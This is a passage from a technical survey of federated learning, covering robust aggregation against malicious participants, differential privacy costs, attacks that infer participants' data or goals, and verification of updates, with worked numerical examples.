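| Average | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.69 |
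| Clipping | 0.83 | 0.69 | 6.08 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 0.75 | 0.56 | 6.69 |
| Mixing, then median | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8.75 |

Mixing followed by the median removes C's influence, which is ideal if C is malicious. The plain median also does well in that case, because training ends between 0.25 and 0.75 whatever C sends, close to the honest agents' best model at 0.5. But if C is honest, the median raises C's loss from 3.69 to 6.69 without protecting anyone from an attack.

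### The breakdown point

No cleverer rule can avoid this problem altogether. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues prove a limit for every possible algorithm. Suppose that f of the n agents are malicious, that the honest agents satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity with G > 0, and that their average loss is smooth and μ-strongly convex. An algorithm can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

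f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · f · G² / (n − (2 + B²) · f)

The share 1/(2 + B²) is the *breakdown point*. The last column below gives the lower bound on ε for 4 malicious agents among 20, in units of G²/(8μ).

| B² | Breakdown point | Most malicious agents among 20 | Unavoidable error with 4 among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | Unlimited |

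The proof uses two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart. Both involve four new agents, one of them malicious. The first agent's loss appears to be minimized at x = 10 and the second's at x = 0, both with curvature 3. The other two agents' losses are also minimized at 0, but with curvature 0.03, so they rise only slightly as x moves away from 0.

In the first scenario, the agent whose target is 0 is malicious, and the honest agents' average loss is lowest at 9.8. In the second, the agent whose target is 10 is malicious, and that average is lowest at 0. All updates are the same in both scenarios. A model halfway between the two minima has an excess loss of about 12 in either scenario, and moving it towards one minimum increases the excess loss in the other scenario.

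These agents satisfy the dissimilarity inequality with G² = 3 and B² = 2. B² is 2 because one of the three honest agents supplies almost the whole average gradient, so the spread is about twice the square of that average. The breakdown point is then 1/4, which is exactly the share of agents that are malicious.

Suppose the two indifferent agents care ten times less. The first agent's apparent goal can then move from 10 to 31.6 without violating the inequality for the same G and B, which raises the excess loss to about 125. Repeating this step makes the error arbitrarily large. Below the breakdown point, B limits how indifferent the two agents can be, so the unavoidable error stays finite.

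### How close existing rules come

To show what a rule can achieve, Allouah and colleagues measure its quality by a coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if its output R always satisfies

‖R − ḡ‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² over the honest agents)

where ḡ is the honest agents' average gradient. The rule's error is therefore proportional to how much the honest agents disagree. If the server uses such a rule in FedSGD with step size 1/L, and κB² < 1, the excess loss after T rounds is at most

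κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) + e^(−(μ/L)(1 − κB²)T) · (initial excess loss)

The first term remains however long training lasts. The second shrinks to zero, but the factor 1 − κB² makes it shrink more slowly than it would without attackers. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). At this minimum, the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the first term is four times the lower bound on the error, which makes the analysis tight up to a constant.

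If a malicious fifth agent joins agents A to D, the best possible κ is 1/3. With G² = 10.625 and B² = 1, the bound on the remaining excess loss is 0.89.

Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that reaches the ideal κ exactly. Mixing followed by the trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of it, which gives an error of the right order but a lower breakdown point. The median alone is worse when attackers are rare, because its κ does not shrink as their share falls.

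An experiment tested the combination of mixing and trimmed mean on a regression task with seven honest and three malicious agents. Each honest agent held a single record, different from all the others, and the malicious agents tried four kinds of attack. The server still learned a good model, though more slowly than without attackers. Theories that assume a uniform bound on dissimilarity could not explain this result.

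A second experiment confirmed that robust rules can fail well before half the agents are malicious. Ten honest agents, each holding images of only one digit, trained a classifier of handwritten digits. With mixing and any of four robust rules, training failed consistently once more than a quarter of the agents were malicious. In a larger regression test with 20 honest agents, the bound predicted the measured error well when a small share of the agents were malicious. When more than a quarter were malicious, the bound was useless because it exceeded the loss at the start of training.

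### Different aims and different stakes

The breakdown point depends on B. Two groups of agents that disagree equally strongly about the best model can therefore tolerate different shares of attackers, if the differences between agents make B larger in one group than in the other.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives both constants for linear regression. The agents' inputs have the same standardised covariance, but their true parameters differ, so their best models would differ even with unlimited data. G² is of the order of the average squared distance between the honest agents' parameters, plus sampling error. B² is inversely proportional to the number of fresh records each agent uses per round.

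With enough records, κB² is therefore below 1 for any fixed κ, and training tolerates any malicious share below one half for which a suitable rule exists. But collecting more records does not remove the error that comes from different parameters.

This is consistent with the breakdown point because standardised inputs give every agent's loss the same curvature, which allows B to be zero. In the running example, C's triple curvature forces B² above 1/3. Differences in what agents want raise the error, and differences in how much they care also lower the share of attackers that any rule can withstand.

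### Which honest agents lose influence

The theorem's guarantee covers the average objective of the honest agents, so an individual honest agent can do badly while the average barely changes. When the median moves the four honest agents from 1.25 to 0.75, A's loss falls by 1, D's falls by 0.5, B's stays the same, and C's rises by 3, but the average rises by only 0.375.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured who bears this cost in real medical data. The audit used more than 54,000 training runs on heart disease records from four hospitals, cancer survival data from six regions and skin lesion images from six centres. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses simple, mostly linear models, and the hospitals differ in their data but not in their goals.

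Without an attacker, the median and similar rules gave the least influence to the hospitals whose updates were furthest from the rest. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had about half an equal share of influence. In the skin data, it was the largest centre. The median cut that centre's influence to 48% of an equal share and raised the smallest centre's to more than 150%. An operator therefore cannot tell from an agent's size whether a rule will reduce its influence.

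The amount of accuracy lost to protection also varied widely between rules. The figures are balanced accuracies on the skin data with no attacker, counting each hospital equally. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average | 49.6% |
| Clipping | 49.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% |
| Median | 44.3% |
| Krum | 23.2% |

Weighting agents by their number of records can let one agent determine the aggregate. In a federation of six skin centres, one held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was always its update. Another centre's accuracy on its own patients fell from 74.3% under weighted averaging to 43.1% under the weighted median. Under this rule, the five smaller centres lost less than one point by leaving the federation.

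When the largest centre turned malicious, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 25.1 points under the weighted median and by 3.8 under the unweighted one. Malkani separated this damage from the loss of the centre's honest data by training a control model without the centre. The distinction matters in small federations. When the largest heart hospital attacked, accuracy under the median fell by nearly 19 points, but the control model without that hospital did just as badly, so the median had stopped the attack and the drop came from losing the hospital's honest data.

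An average over hospitals can also hide the harm an attack does to one of them. In the heart data, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points with median aggregation, even under the attack that did the least damage on average. With plain averaging, the worst-served hospital lost only 0.3 points, so the median, although a robust rule, made an honest hospital more vulnerable in that case.

### What newer rules change

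*Bucketing* averages the updates in random groups and then applies a robust rule to the group averages, which are more alike than the original updates. But one malicious update can corrupt its whole group's average, so the rule may tolerate a smaller share of malicious updates. With groups of two, a rule's breakdown point can fall from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case, according to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026).

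Another difficulty is that some rules need a threshold, such as the clipping distance, that depends on how much the honest agents differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, propose a filter called CAF that needs only an upper bound on f. The server gives every update a weight of 1 and then repeats three steps:

1. It computes the weighted average and finds the direction in which the updates vary most around it.
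2. It lowers the weight of each update according to its squared distance from the average in that direction. The furthest update gets a weight of zero.
3. It stops once the total weight is below n − 2f, and returns the average for which the largest variation was smallest.

This removes a setting that is hard to choose, but it still harms honest outliers. With agents A to D and f = 1, the first pass gives C a weight of zero, and training ends at 0.54. C's loss is then 8.41, which is worse than under the plain median. The filter was part of a method that also protects privacy, and combining the two aims has further drawbacks.

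### Partly local models under attack

An agent can reduce its exposure to attackers, and to a rule that discounts it, by relying less on the shared model. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, let agent i minimise

(1 − λ) · F_i(x) + λ · (average objective of the honest agents)

In each round, the agent sends its model to all the others, receives their gradients at that model and combines them with a robust rule. It then updates its model using a weighted average of its own gradient, with weight 1 − λ, and the robust aggregate, with weight λ. The agent therefore trains alone when λ = 0 and collaborates fully when λ = 1. The bound on the optimisation error from attackers is proportional to λ²κG², so halving λ cuts the bound to a quarter.

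For estimating a mean from m records with noise variance σ², they also derive the best λ. Let h = n − f be the number of honest agents, g the distance between the agent's true mean and the honest average, and Δ² the variance of the honest agents' true means. With v = (1 − 1/h) · σ²/m,

λ = v / ((1 + κ) · v + g² + κΔ²)

This value minimises an upper bound on the error, so it is a guide rather than an exact optimum. The table applies it to the four agents' means, with ten records each and σ² = 4 as before. One malicious agent joins in the last column, and κ has its ideal value of 1/3.

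| Agent | Best λ without attackers | Best λ with one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 22% |
| B | 95% | 50% |
| C | 19% | 16% |
| D | 68% | 41% |

The attacker hardly affects C, which gained little from the shared estimate. B loses most, because it relied almost entirely on the others.

For classification, the best λ is roughly

(√(p/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) · G²)

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here p measures the complexity of the model class, and Φ bounds the difference between the agent's expected loss and the honest average, whatever the model. If Φ exceeds √(p/m), the agent should train alone even without attackers. Otherwise, more attackers or more dissimilar gradients reduce how much it should collaborate.

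In simulations with 600 agents estimating means, 150 of them malicious, the right λ halved the error compared with training alone. In the other experiments, 20 agents learned to detect phishing or recognise digits. When nine of them were malicious, full collaboration gave an accuracy below 50% on the agents' own test data. When three or six were malicious and agents had few local records, an intermediate λ gave the highest accuracy in recognising digits.

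The classification theorem assumes a uniform cap on dissimilarity (B = 0) and a bounded set of models. The method is also resource-intensive because each agent acts as the server for its own model. Twenty agents have to run twenty federated trainings at once.

### Sharing only what honest agents have in common

Sharing a trunk and keeping the heads private, as the drug companies in MELLODDY did, can remove the disagreement that attackers exploit. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, analyse a version in which each agent fits its private head to its own data, then computes a gradient for the shared trunk on separate data. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule.

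Suppose there is one trunk from which every honest agent can predict its own targets with a suitable head. At that trunk, each agent's remaining errors are only noise, so no honest agent would benefit from changing it. G therefore approaches zero as the agents collect more data. The error bound has no term for differences between the agents' heads, and the damage attackers can still do shrinks with more records and rounds.

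For agents with different goals, this guarantee is much better than one for a single shared model. It depends on such a trunk existing and on training staying close enough to it for the assumptions to hold. The theorem also requires each agent to fit its head exactly in every round.

### Attackers in federated reinforcement learning

Honest agents also converge to the same answer if they act in the same environment with the same rewards. Maity and Mitra (2026) use this in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* to learn action values when a share ε of N agents is malicious. Each agent uses a long batch of experience to estimate, for every state and action, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Long batches make the honest agents' estimates similar. The server then combines all the estimates with a trimmed mean and updates its table of action values once per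 batch.

With T steps of experience per agent, the largest error in the table is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

where λ is here the frequency with which an agent visits its least visited combination of state and action. Both terms vanish as T grows, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the second one. If 10 of 100 agents are malicious, the bound is a fifth of what it would be for one agent alone. With 10,000 agents and the same malicious share, it is still about a ninth.

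The theorem does not cover agents with different rewards. Their action values would differ however much experience they collected, so the robust rule would again discount honest outliers. If the agents have the same transitions, a more promising approach is to share transition estimates, as in PF-UCBVI, and aggregate them using a robust rule. Enough honest agents would need to visit each state-action pair, which is hard to ensure if only one agent has a reason to visit it.

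### A procedure for choosing a rule

1. **Estimate G and B** from a training log, as described earlier, in a trial run with agents whose identity and software the operator has checked. If that is impossible, repeat the estimate for every group of n − f agents and use the worst result. The honest agents are one of these groups. With 20 agents and f = 4, there are 4,845 groups, which a computer can check quickly.
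2. **Bound the number of attackers.** Count the organisations that control agents, not just the agents, because one organisation may run several. If f/n is at or above 1/(2 + B²), no rule offers a guarantee. The operator then has to vet the members more strictly, or let them train partly or wholly on their own.
3. **Choose the rule.** Malkani's results favour clipping for a few hospitals, while mixing with a trimmed mean has the stronger theory. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 agents. The operator should not weight updates by record counts inside a median or clipping rule, since one large agent could then control the result.
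4. **Test the rule without attackers.** Train once with the average and once with the robust rule, and compare every agent's loss, not just the mean. In the running example, this test would show at once that C pays for the median.
5. **Simulate attacks**, with each agent in turn as the attacker, and train a control model without that agent. The difference between the attacked model and the control is the damage that the rule failed to prevent.
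6. **Give discounted agents an alternative.** If an honest agent does worse under the rule than alone, offer it a private head or a partly local model before it leaves. If the members cannot agree that it is honest, they have to decide whether they would rather risk an attack or lose an honest member, because its updates cannot settle the question.

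## Protecting data and goals from other participants

Robust aggregation rules compare the agents' individual updates, the same updates that an agent with private data would want to hide. How much an agent has to hide depends on who might see its updates.

### Who sees what

| Observer | What it sees | What protects an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | The finished model | Noise in the model |
| Another agent | Every model the server sends out | Noise in the sum of the updates |
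| Curious server | Every agent's update in every round | Secure aggregation, or noise the agent adds before sending |
| Server colluding with some agents | Also those agents' updates, noise and secret numbers | Noise from agents outside the group |

Under central differential privacy, the agents trust the server to add noise, which protects them from outsiders and each other. Under local differential privacy, each agent adds noise before it sends anything, so it doesn't need to trust anyone else. Secure aggregation alone gives little protection in a small federation. With two agents, for example, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

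Zhao (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, surveys attacks on federated learning and finds that keeping data local fails to protect it in a wide variety of settings. Federated reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacker guesses states, actions and rewards, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the gradient an agent sent. The paper gives a hospital's medical records as an example of a target.

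Some attackers also interfere with training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), another survey, considers these active attacks riskier than passive ones, which only observe. In one active attack, a participant raises the model's loss on a record it suspects another agent holds. If the loss then falls unusually fast, some agent is probably training on that record. The attack damages the shared model, which deters only agents that need the model.

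### Clipping and noise

An agent can limit how far one record moves its update, then hide that movement in random noise. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, have each agent do this in every round:

1. The agent draws b of its m records at random and computes a gradient for each.
2. It shortens every gradient longer than a limit c to length c, then averages the b gradients.
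3. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of the average.
4. It mixes the result into a running average of its earlier noisy gradients, and sends that to the server.

Replacing one record changes the average in step 2 by at most 2c/b. To protect its whole dataset, an agent clips the average itself. Replacing all its records can then change the update by up to 2c, however many records it has.

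Protecting a whole dataset takes much more noise than protecting one record. Over a long run of T rounds, protecting one record takes a σ of order c · √(T · log(1/δ))/(εm), which shrinks as the agent collects records. Protecting the whole dataset takes about 4c · √(T · log(1/δ))/ε. With c = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 rounds, this second σ is 136, while the update has length at most 1 before noise is added. Averaging reduces the noise to 0.14 across a million phones, but only to 68 across four hospitals.

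A phone usually holds one person's data, so its owner needs protection for the whole dataset. A hospital can protect its patients record by record if each patient has only one record. For a patient with five records, the guaranteed ε is about five times as large.

### Why the proof survives different goals

Suppose an agent's clipped average is g with its real data and g′ after the replacement. Because the noise is normal, the probability density of sending y in the first case, divided by that in the second, is

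exp((‖y − g′‖² − ‖y − g‖²)/(2σ²))

Because clipping limits the distance between g and g′, a large enough σ keeps the ratio below e^ε except in outcomes whose total probability is at most δ. Each round adds to the privacy loss, but standard theorems bound the total even if every new model depends on everything the agents have sent so far.

This proof needs no assumption about what the agents minimise. A and C may want opposite models, and their gradients may differ by any amount. The proof holds even if the server chooses models designed to extract data, because the agent clips its gradient whatever model it receives. The agent only has to clip, add its own noise and stop after the planned number of rounds.

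The guarantee is more fragile if agents rely on each other's noise. Suppose 100 agents use secure aggregation and each adds a hundredth of the required variance. If 50 of them add none, the variance halves and the standard deviation falls by a factor of √2. Since ε is roughly inversely proportional to the standard deviation, it rises by a factor of about 1.4, or somewhat more when ε is large. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 1 becomes 1.4, and an ε of 10 becomes about 15.

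If k of N agents omit or reveal their noise, ε rises by a factor of about √(N/(N − k)). Colluding agents that do add their noise cause the same loss of privacy as those that omit it, because they can subtract it from the sum afterwards. An operator can prepare for k such agents by having each agent add 1/(N − k) of the required noise variance. Preparing for 50 dishonest agents among 100 doubles the noise variance in the model if all 100 are honest.

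An agent that cares more about accuracy than about other agents' privacy has a reason to leave out the noise it is supposed to add, and secure aggregation hides the omission. Under local differential privacy, leaving out the noise would expose only that agent's own data.

### What clipping does to the result

The privacy proof still holds when agents have different goals, but the protection can change where training ends. Suppose agents A to D each clip their gradients to a maximum length of 1. At x = 0.75, their gradients are 1.5, −0.5, −7.5 and 0.5. Clipping changes A's to 1 and C's to −1, so the four gradients sum to zero and training stops at x = 0.75 instead of 1.25.

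| Clipping limit | Where training ends | C's loss | Noise needed, relative to a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 6.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 6.08 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 1.25 | 3.69 | 4.5 |

A higher limit reduces the bias but requires more noise. A low limit hurts agent C most, because its loss is steep and its optimum is far from the others'. At a limit of 1, agent C does as badly as it does under the median.

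Clipping individual records can cause a larger bias. If the agents have the sixteen records from the data-heterogeneity example and clip each record's gradient to length 1, training ends at 0.21 instead of 1.25. Some of this shift would occur even if the agents trained alone. For example, clipping moves agent D's own optimum from 0.5 to −0.33 because its one record with a high target loses most of its influence. Keeping the result at 1.25 would require a clipping limit of 13.5, the length of the gradient from agent C's record with input 3.

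Allouah and colleagues avoid the problem in their convergence theorem by assuming that no record's gradient exceeds the clipping limit, so clipping changes nothing. The gradients of quadratic losses have no such limit over all x. Even for x between 0 and 2, agent C's gradient reaches a length of 12.

Clipping also limits how much participants can gain by exaggerating their gradients. At 0.75, the gradients of A and C are already at the clipping limit, so A and C gain nothing by multiplying them. B's gradient is still below the limit, so B can move the result to 0.95 by multiplying its gradient by ten.

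### The price of combining privacy with robustness

When agents add noise before sending, malicious updates are harder to detect because the honest ones look more scattered. The 2023 paper gives a lower bound on the resulting error. Suppose n agents have m records each, f of the agents are malicious, and the model has d parameters. Any algorithm that protects each record from a curious server and the other agents, while tolerating the malicious ones, can have an excess loss of at least the order of

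d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

up to logarithmic factors.

The first term is the error that privacy adds even without attackers. The proof considers the case where all n agents have the same dataset, so the algorithm in effect publishes that dataset's average, with an ε about √n times as large. The term then follows from a known limit on how accurate such a publication can be.

The second term is the additional error from combining privacy with robustness. In this part of the proof, one agent has a real dataset, f agents have only records equal to −1, and the rest have only records equal to +1. The server cannot identify the honest agents, so its answer must be acceptable for every possible group of n − f honest agents. The answer must therefore partly reflect the real dataset's average, and privacy limits how accurately it can.

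The third term is the cost of robustness alone, which comes from disagreement between honest agents.

With 20 agents (4 of them malicious), 1,000 records per agent, 100 parameters and ε = 0.01, the three terms are 0.05, 0.002 and 0.2 · G², ignoring constants. Ten times as many records would make the first two terms a hundred times smaller, but would not change the third if the agents disagree because they have different goals.

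The theorem concerns estimating a mean, where all agents' loss functions have the same curvature, so a uniform cap on dissimilarity is possible. Guarantees that also cover agents with different curvatures cannot be better in the worst case. The proof requires a very small ε, at most 0.015 for 20 agents with 1,000 records each. A different proof would remove this restriction but give a slightly weaker bound.

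An algorithm using the four steps above matches the bound up to a logarithmic factor for smooth, strongly convex losses. For every group of n − f agents, its server computes how much the updates vary in the direction where they vary most, then averages the group with the smallest such variation. This is slow in large federations because the number of groups grows exponentially with f. The median is faster, but the second term in its guarantee is d times as large.

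A trustworthy server can filter the updates before adding noise. Other researchers have found that privacy and robustness support each other in this setup.

### CafCor: noise that mostly cancels

Allouah and colleagues designed CafCor in 2025 to come close to the accuracy possible with a trusted server, without using one. It protects each agent's whole dataset and uses the CAF filter described in the previous section.

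1. Before training, every pair of agents agrees on a secret seed, from which both can generate the same random noise.
2. In each round, every agent clips its average gradient.
3. For each pair, one agent adds the shared noise to its update and the other subtracts it.
4. Each agent also adds some independent noise of its own, and sends a running average of its noisy gradients.
5. The server combines these with the CAF filter.

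CafCor's shared noise cancels in a plain sum, like the random numbers in secure aggregation. Those numbers make a single update meaningless to the server, but CafCor's noise is small enough that a filter can still compare updates. If the filter gives agents unequal weights, some of the shared noise remains in the result.

If 10 of 100 agents are malicious and collude with the server, the independent noise needs about 1/45 of the variance that local differential privacy would require. The next table compares the main error term from the noise, ignoring constants and logarithms. It assumes 100 agents, 10 of them malicious in the CafCor rows.

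| Method | Error relative to a trusted server |
|---|---|
| Trusted server, no attackers | 1 |
| CafCor | 11 |
| Local differential privacy, no attackers | 100 |
| CafCor with a trimmed mean instead of the CAF filter | 1,000 |

CafCor requires the server to follow the protocol and each pair of agents to keep their shared seeds secret. If an agent colludes and gives the server its seeds, the server can subtract the noise that agent shares with honest agents. With ten colluders among 100 agents, an honest agent still has 89 shared noise terms that the server can't subtract. If all the other agents collude, only the honest agent's independent noise remains. If the noise was set for ten colluders, the honest agent's ε would then be about 6.7 times as large as planned.

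The paper claims that agents can leave out the independent noise if at least one malicious agent keeps its seeds secret. This is risky because it works only if that agent also leaves the matching noise out of its own update. If every agent follows the protocol, the shared noise cancels and the server can compute the exact sum of the gradients. An operator should therefore keep the independent noise.

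In the main experiments, 100 agents trained a network with 431,080 parameters for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). With five malicious agents that did not collude with the server, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, as good as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Collusion lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points on MNIST and almost not at all on Fashion-MNIST. With ten malicious agents, collusion lowered accuracy more, but CafCor was still much more accurate than local differential privacy, which reached roughly 30% at most.

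These results show that the cancelling noise preserves accuracy, but the formal privacy in the experiments was very weak, with ε at 26 to 28 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. An ε of 26.4 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 290 billion. The honest agents also had similar data, so the comparison is not evidence about agents with different goals. In a second set of experiments, agents had different mixes of labels and CAF usually beat other robust rules, but this setup relied on a trusted server and protected only single records.

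### Goals as secrets

A company may care more about hiding its goal than about hiding any single record. Record-level privacy does not protect the goal, because it is defined by comparing two datasets that differ in one record while the agent's loss function stays the same.

In the running example, agent C sends −12 at x = 0 and −9.75 at x = 0.375. A straight line through these points has slope 6 and reaches zero at x = 2. The server therefore needs only two updates to learn C's preferred value (x = 2) and how strongly C prefers it (the slope).

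*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to linear regression with d parameters. An observer who sees more than d exchanges between an agent and the server can compute the agent's own optimum. The result is exact if the agent uses all its records in every step, and approximate if it uses random samples. An active attacker who alters the models sent to an agent may be able to do the same for other kinds of model.

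An agent's own optimum also helps an attacker recover its data. Suppose the attacker knows everything about a record except the answer to one yes-or-no question. It tries both answers and keeps the one that fits the agent's own model better. For least squares, Diana and colleagues prove that the share of correct guesses is at least

1 − 4E/w²

where E is the model's mean squared error on the agent's data and w is the weight of the unknown attribute. With E = 0.01 and w = 0.5, at least 84% of the guesses are right. In their test with a neural network and US income data, knowing the agent's own best model made attacks up to 30 percentage points more accurate.

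Record-level noise hardly hides an agent's goal if the agent has many records. An observer who combines the updates from all rounds can estimate a gradient with an error of order c · √log(1/δ)/(εm). With c = 12, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and m = 1,000 records, this error is about 0.04, compared with C's gradient of −12.

Protecting an agent's whole dataset also hides its goal. The proof relies only on the clipping limit, so it still holds when the agent's loss function is replaced along with its data. But the noise this requires would prevent a federation of four organisations from learning anything useful.

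Secure aggregation would hide each agent's individual goal, but an agent could still learn the others' combined goal. Suppose agent A sees the models 0, 0.375 and 0.6375 in the first rounds of FedSGD. It can calculate the sum of all gradients from each change in the model, then subtract its own gradient. The remainders are −15 and −11.25, which lie on the line 10x − 15, where x is the model. The line reaches zero at 1.5, so A now knows that the other three agents would settle there without it.

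Sharing only part of a network can also reveal goals. In *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) test whether an attacker can tell if a task was part of training just by sending inputs to the shared trunk and seeing the resulting features. Their attacks rely on the fact that a trunk tends to produce related features for inputs from the same task. The attacks worked on face images and text even when the attacker had only new examples of the task, and were considerably stronger with the original training examples. A similar attack might tell a company in a federation like MELLODDY whether a rival is working on a particular protein, but the study did not test drug data.

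### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from a policy. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a privacy attack. The attacker knows the environment and the trained policy, and searches for a reward function under which that policy beats the alternatives by a large margin. Many reward functions usually qualify, so the attacker picks the one whose rewards have the smallest total magnitude.

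Prakash and colleagues trained agents in 24 small grid worlds, using eight private training methods with values of ε from 0.1 to 10, as well as training without noise. The distance between the true and the reconstructed rewards did not depend on ε. They conclude that private training fails to protect rewards.

The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests, because an attack that is equally inaccurate at every ε would produce the same flat curves. The variance of the reconstructed rewards between repeated runs was also only on the order of 10⁻¹⁹, even for a method that adds noise with a standard deviation of 83 to its value estimates, so it is doubtful that the noise reached the policies.

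A stronger, theoretical reason to expect leaks is that an agent can't pursue its goal effectively while hiding it from someone who sees its whole policy. In their definition, a private policy barely changes when the rewards change slightly, which may hide the exact size of a reward but not a vehicle's destination. Suppose a policy were private even when the destination changed, with ε = 0.1 and negligible δ, and there were ten possible destinations. A vehicle would then be at most 1.105 times as likely to reach a given place when it is the destination as when it isn't. Averaged over the ten destinations, vehicles would reach the right one at most about 11% of the time.

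*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies the same approach to language models. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward from a model's outputs, in a simple demonstration with 500 short sentences that each end in a toxic or non-toxic adjective.

An agent can instead mislead observers about its goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes an agent that tries to earn a high reward while making it hard for an observer to tell which of several possible reward functions is real. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) warns that deception planned for one trajectory can still reveal the reward over several, and reports that its own method hides rewards better than earlier ones. In a federation, a vehicle could make detours to other destinations to obscure its own. The detours would lower its reward,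 but its reports about the roads would remain true.

Agents that share only facts about the environment can also reveal their goals. In PF-UCBVI, agents keep their rewards local and send visit counts. An agent takes one action in one state at each step, so in an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, its counts for one episode are five ones and 195 zeros. The ones identify its trajectory. Since the agent takes the actions that look best for its own reward, a series of trajectories reveals its goal. The algorithm as Woo and colleagues describe it includes neither secure aggregation nor noise.

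Secure aggregation would suit it well, because the server needs only sums of counts. Adding noise would make those counts less accurate. Protecting a single episode with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 15 to every transition count. After 1,500 episodes with 16 agents, the average count would be 60, and the accumulated noise would have a standard deviation of about 590. Publishing the counts less often would reduce the noise, but agents would have to plan with older counts.

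### When privacy-sensitive agents still gain

An agent that values privacy should join only if the improvement in its model outweighs what it reveals. Tsoy, Mihalkova and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Mutual Benefits from Federated Learning in Privacy-Sensitive Domains*, express this as a utility:

−ε² − λ · (expected squared error)

Here λ is how much the agent cares about accuracy. N agents each have m records with noise variance σ², all want to estimate the same mean, and each adds noise with standard deviation α to the average that it sends. Its privacy loss is ε = κ/α, where κ is larger if one record can move the average further. If all agents have the same λ, some noise level makes joining worthwhile for everyone exactly when

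(N − 1) · λ > κ² · (m/σ²)²

In the simulated setting, each agent has 100 records, σ² is 100 and the records span a range of 20, which gives κ = 0.87. At least nine agents have to take part when λ = 0.1, and at least 77 when λ = 0.01. Twenty agents with λ = 0.1 would do best with α = 5.8. Each would then have an ε of about 0.15, and its squared error would fall from 1 to 0.65.

For strongly convex losses, Tsoy and colleagues find a similar condition for mutual benefit, but the number of agents required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which makes training a model with many parameters harder to justify.

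If agents value accuracy differently, the server can let those that care more about privacy add more noise. In simulations with five agents, this gave a more accurate result than adding equal noise for every agent. But an agent could exploit this by overstating how much it values privacy. It would then contribute a noisier estimate and still receive what the others send.

Tsoy and colleagues also prove that, with enough agents, joining becomes worthwhile for everyone, assuming that the error approaches zero as the federation grows. That assumption fails when agents have different goals, because an agent that uses the shared estimate has a squared error of at least the squared gap between its own true mean and the average.

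In the earlier example with ten records per agent, joining lowered only B's and D's errors, by 0.28 and 0.16. If all four agents add noise with variance α² to their estimates, the error of the average rises by α²/4. Joining therefore stops helping D once α² exceeds 0.64, and B once it exceeds 1.14. If each agent's records span a range of 8, one record can move its average by 0.8, which equals the standard deviation of the noise at D's limit. The two agents that benefit from the federation would therefore get little privacy, and ε would not measure the effect on their goals.

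## Verifying updates and auditing participants

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that robust aggregation rules and audits depend on. The server can compute an average from the sum alone, but computing a median or investigating why agent C's update is so large requires the individual updates.

A server could compute a median on encrypted numbers, but only slowly. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) that sorting takes many comparisons, and that each must run for its worst-case time because stopping early would reveal something about the numbers.

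Kale (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, describes three options for verification. The operator can hide the updates and test only their sum and the finished model. It can let a trusted component inspect every update. Or it can keep the updates hidden and have agents prove selected facts about them.

### Five claims to check

| Claim | What can support it | What stays open |
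|---|---|---|
| The update is within bounds | A range proof by the agent | Whether the update is honest |
| The server combined the updates correctly | A proof by the server, or trusted hardware | Whether the rule treats every agent fairly |
| Someone added the promised noise | Jointly chosen randomness with a proof, or trusted hardware | Whether the noise is large enough |
| Training ran as stated on committed data | A proof of training, trusted hardware, or an auditor who repeats the training | Whether the data are true |
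| The data are true | Outside evidence, such as readings signed by a meter | Whether the agent left out other data |

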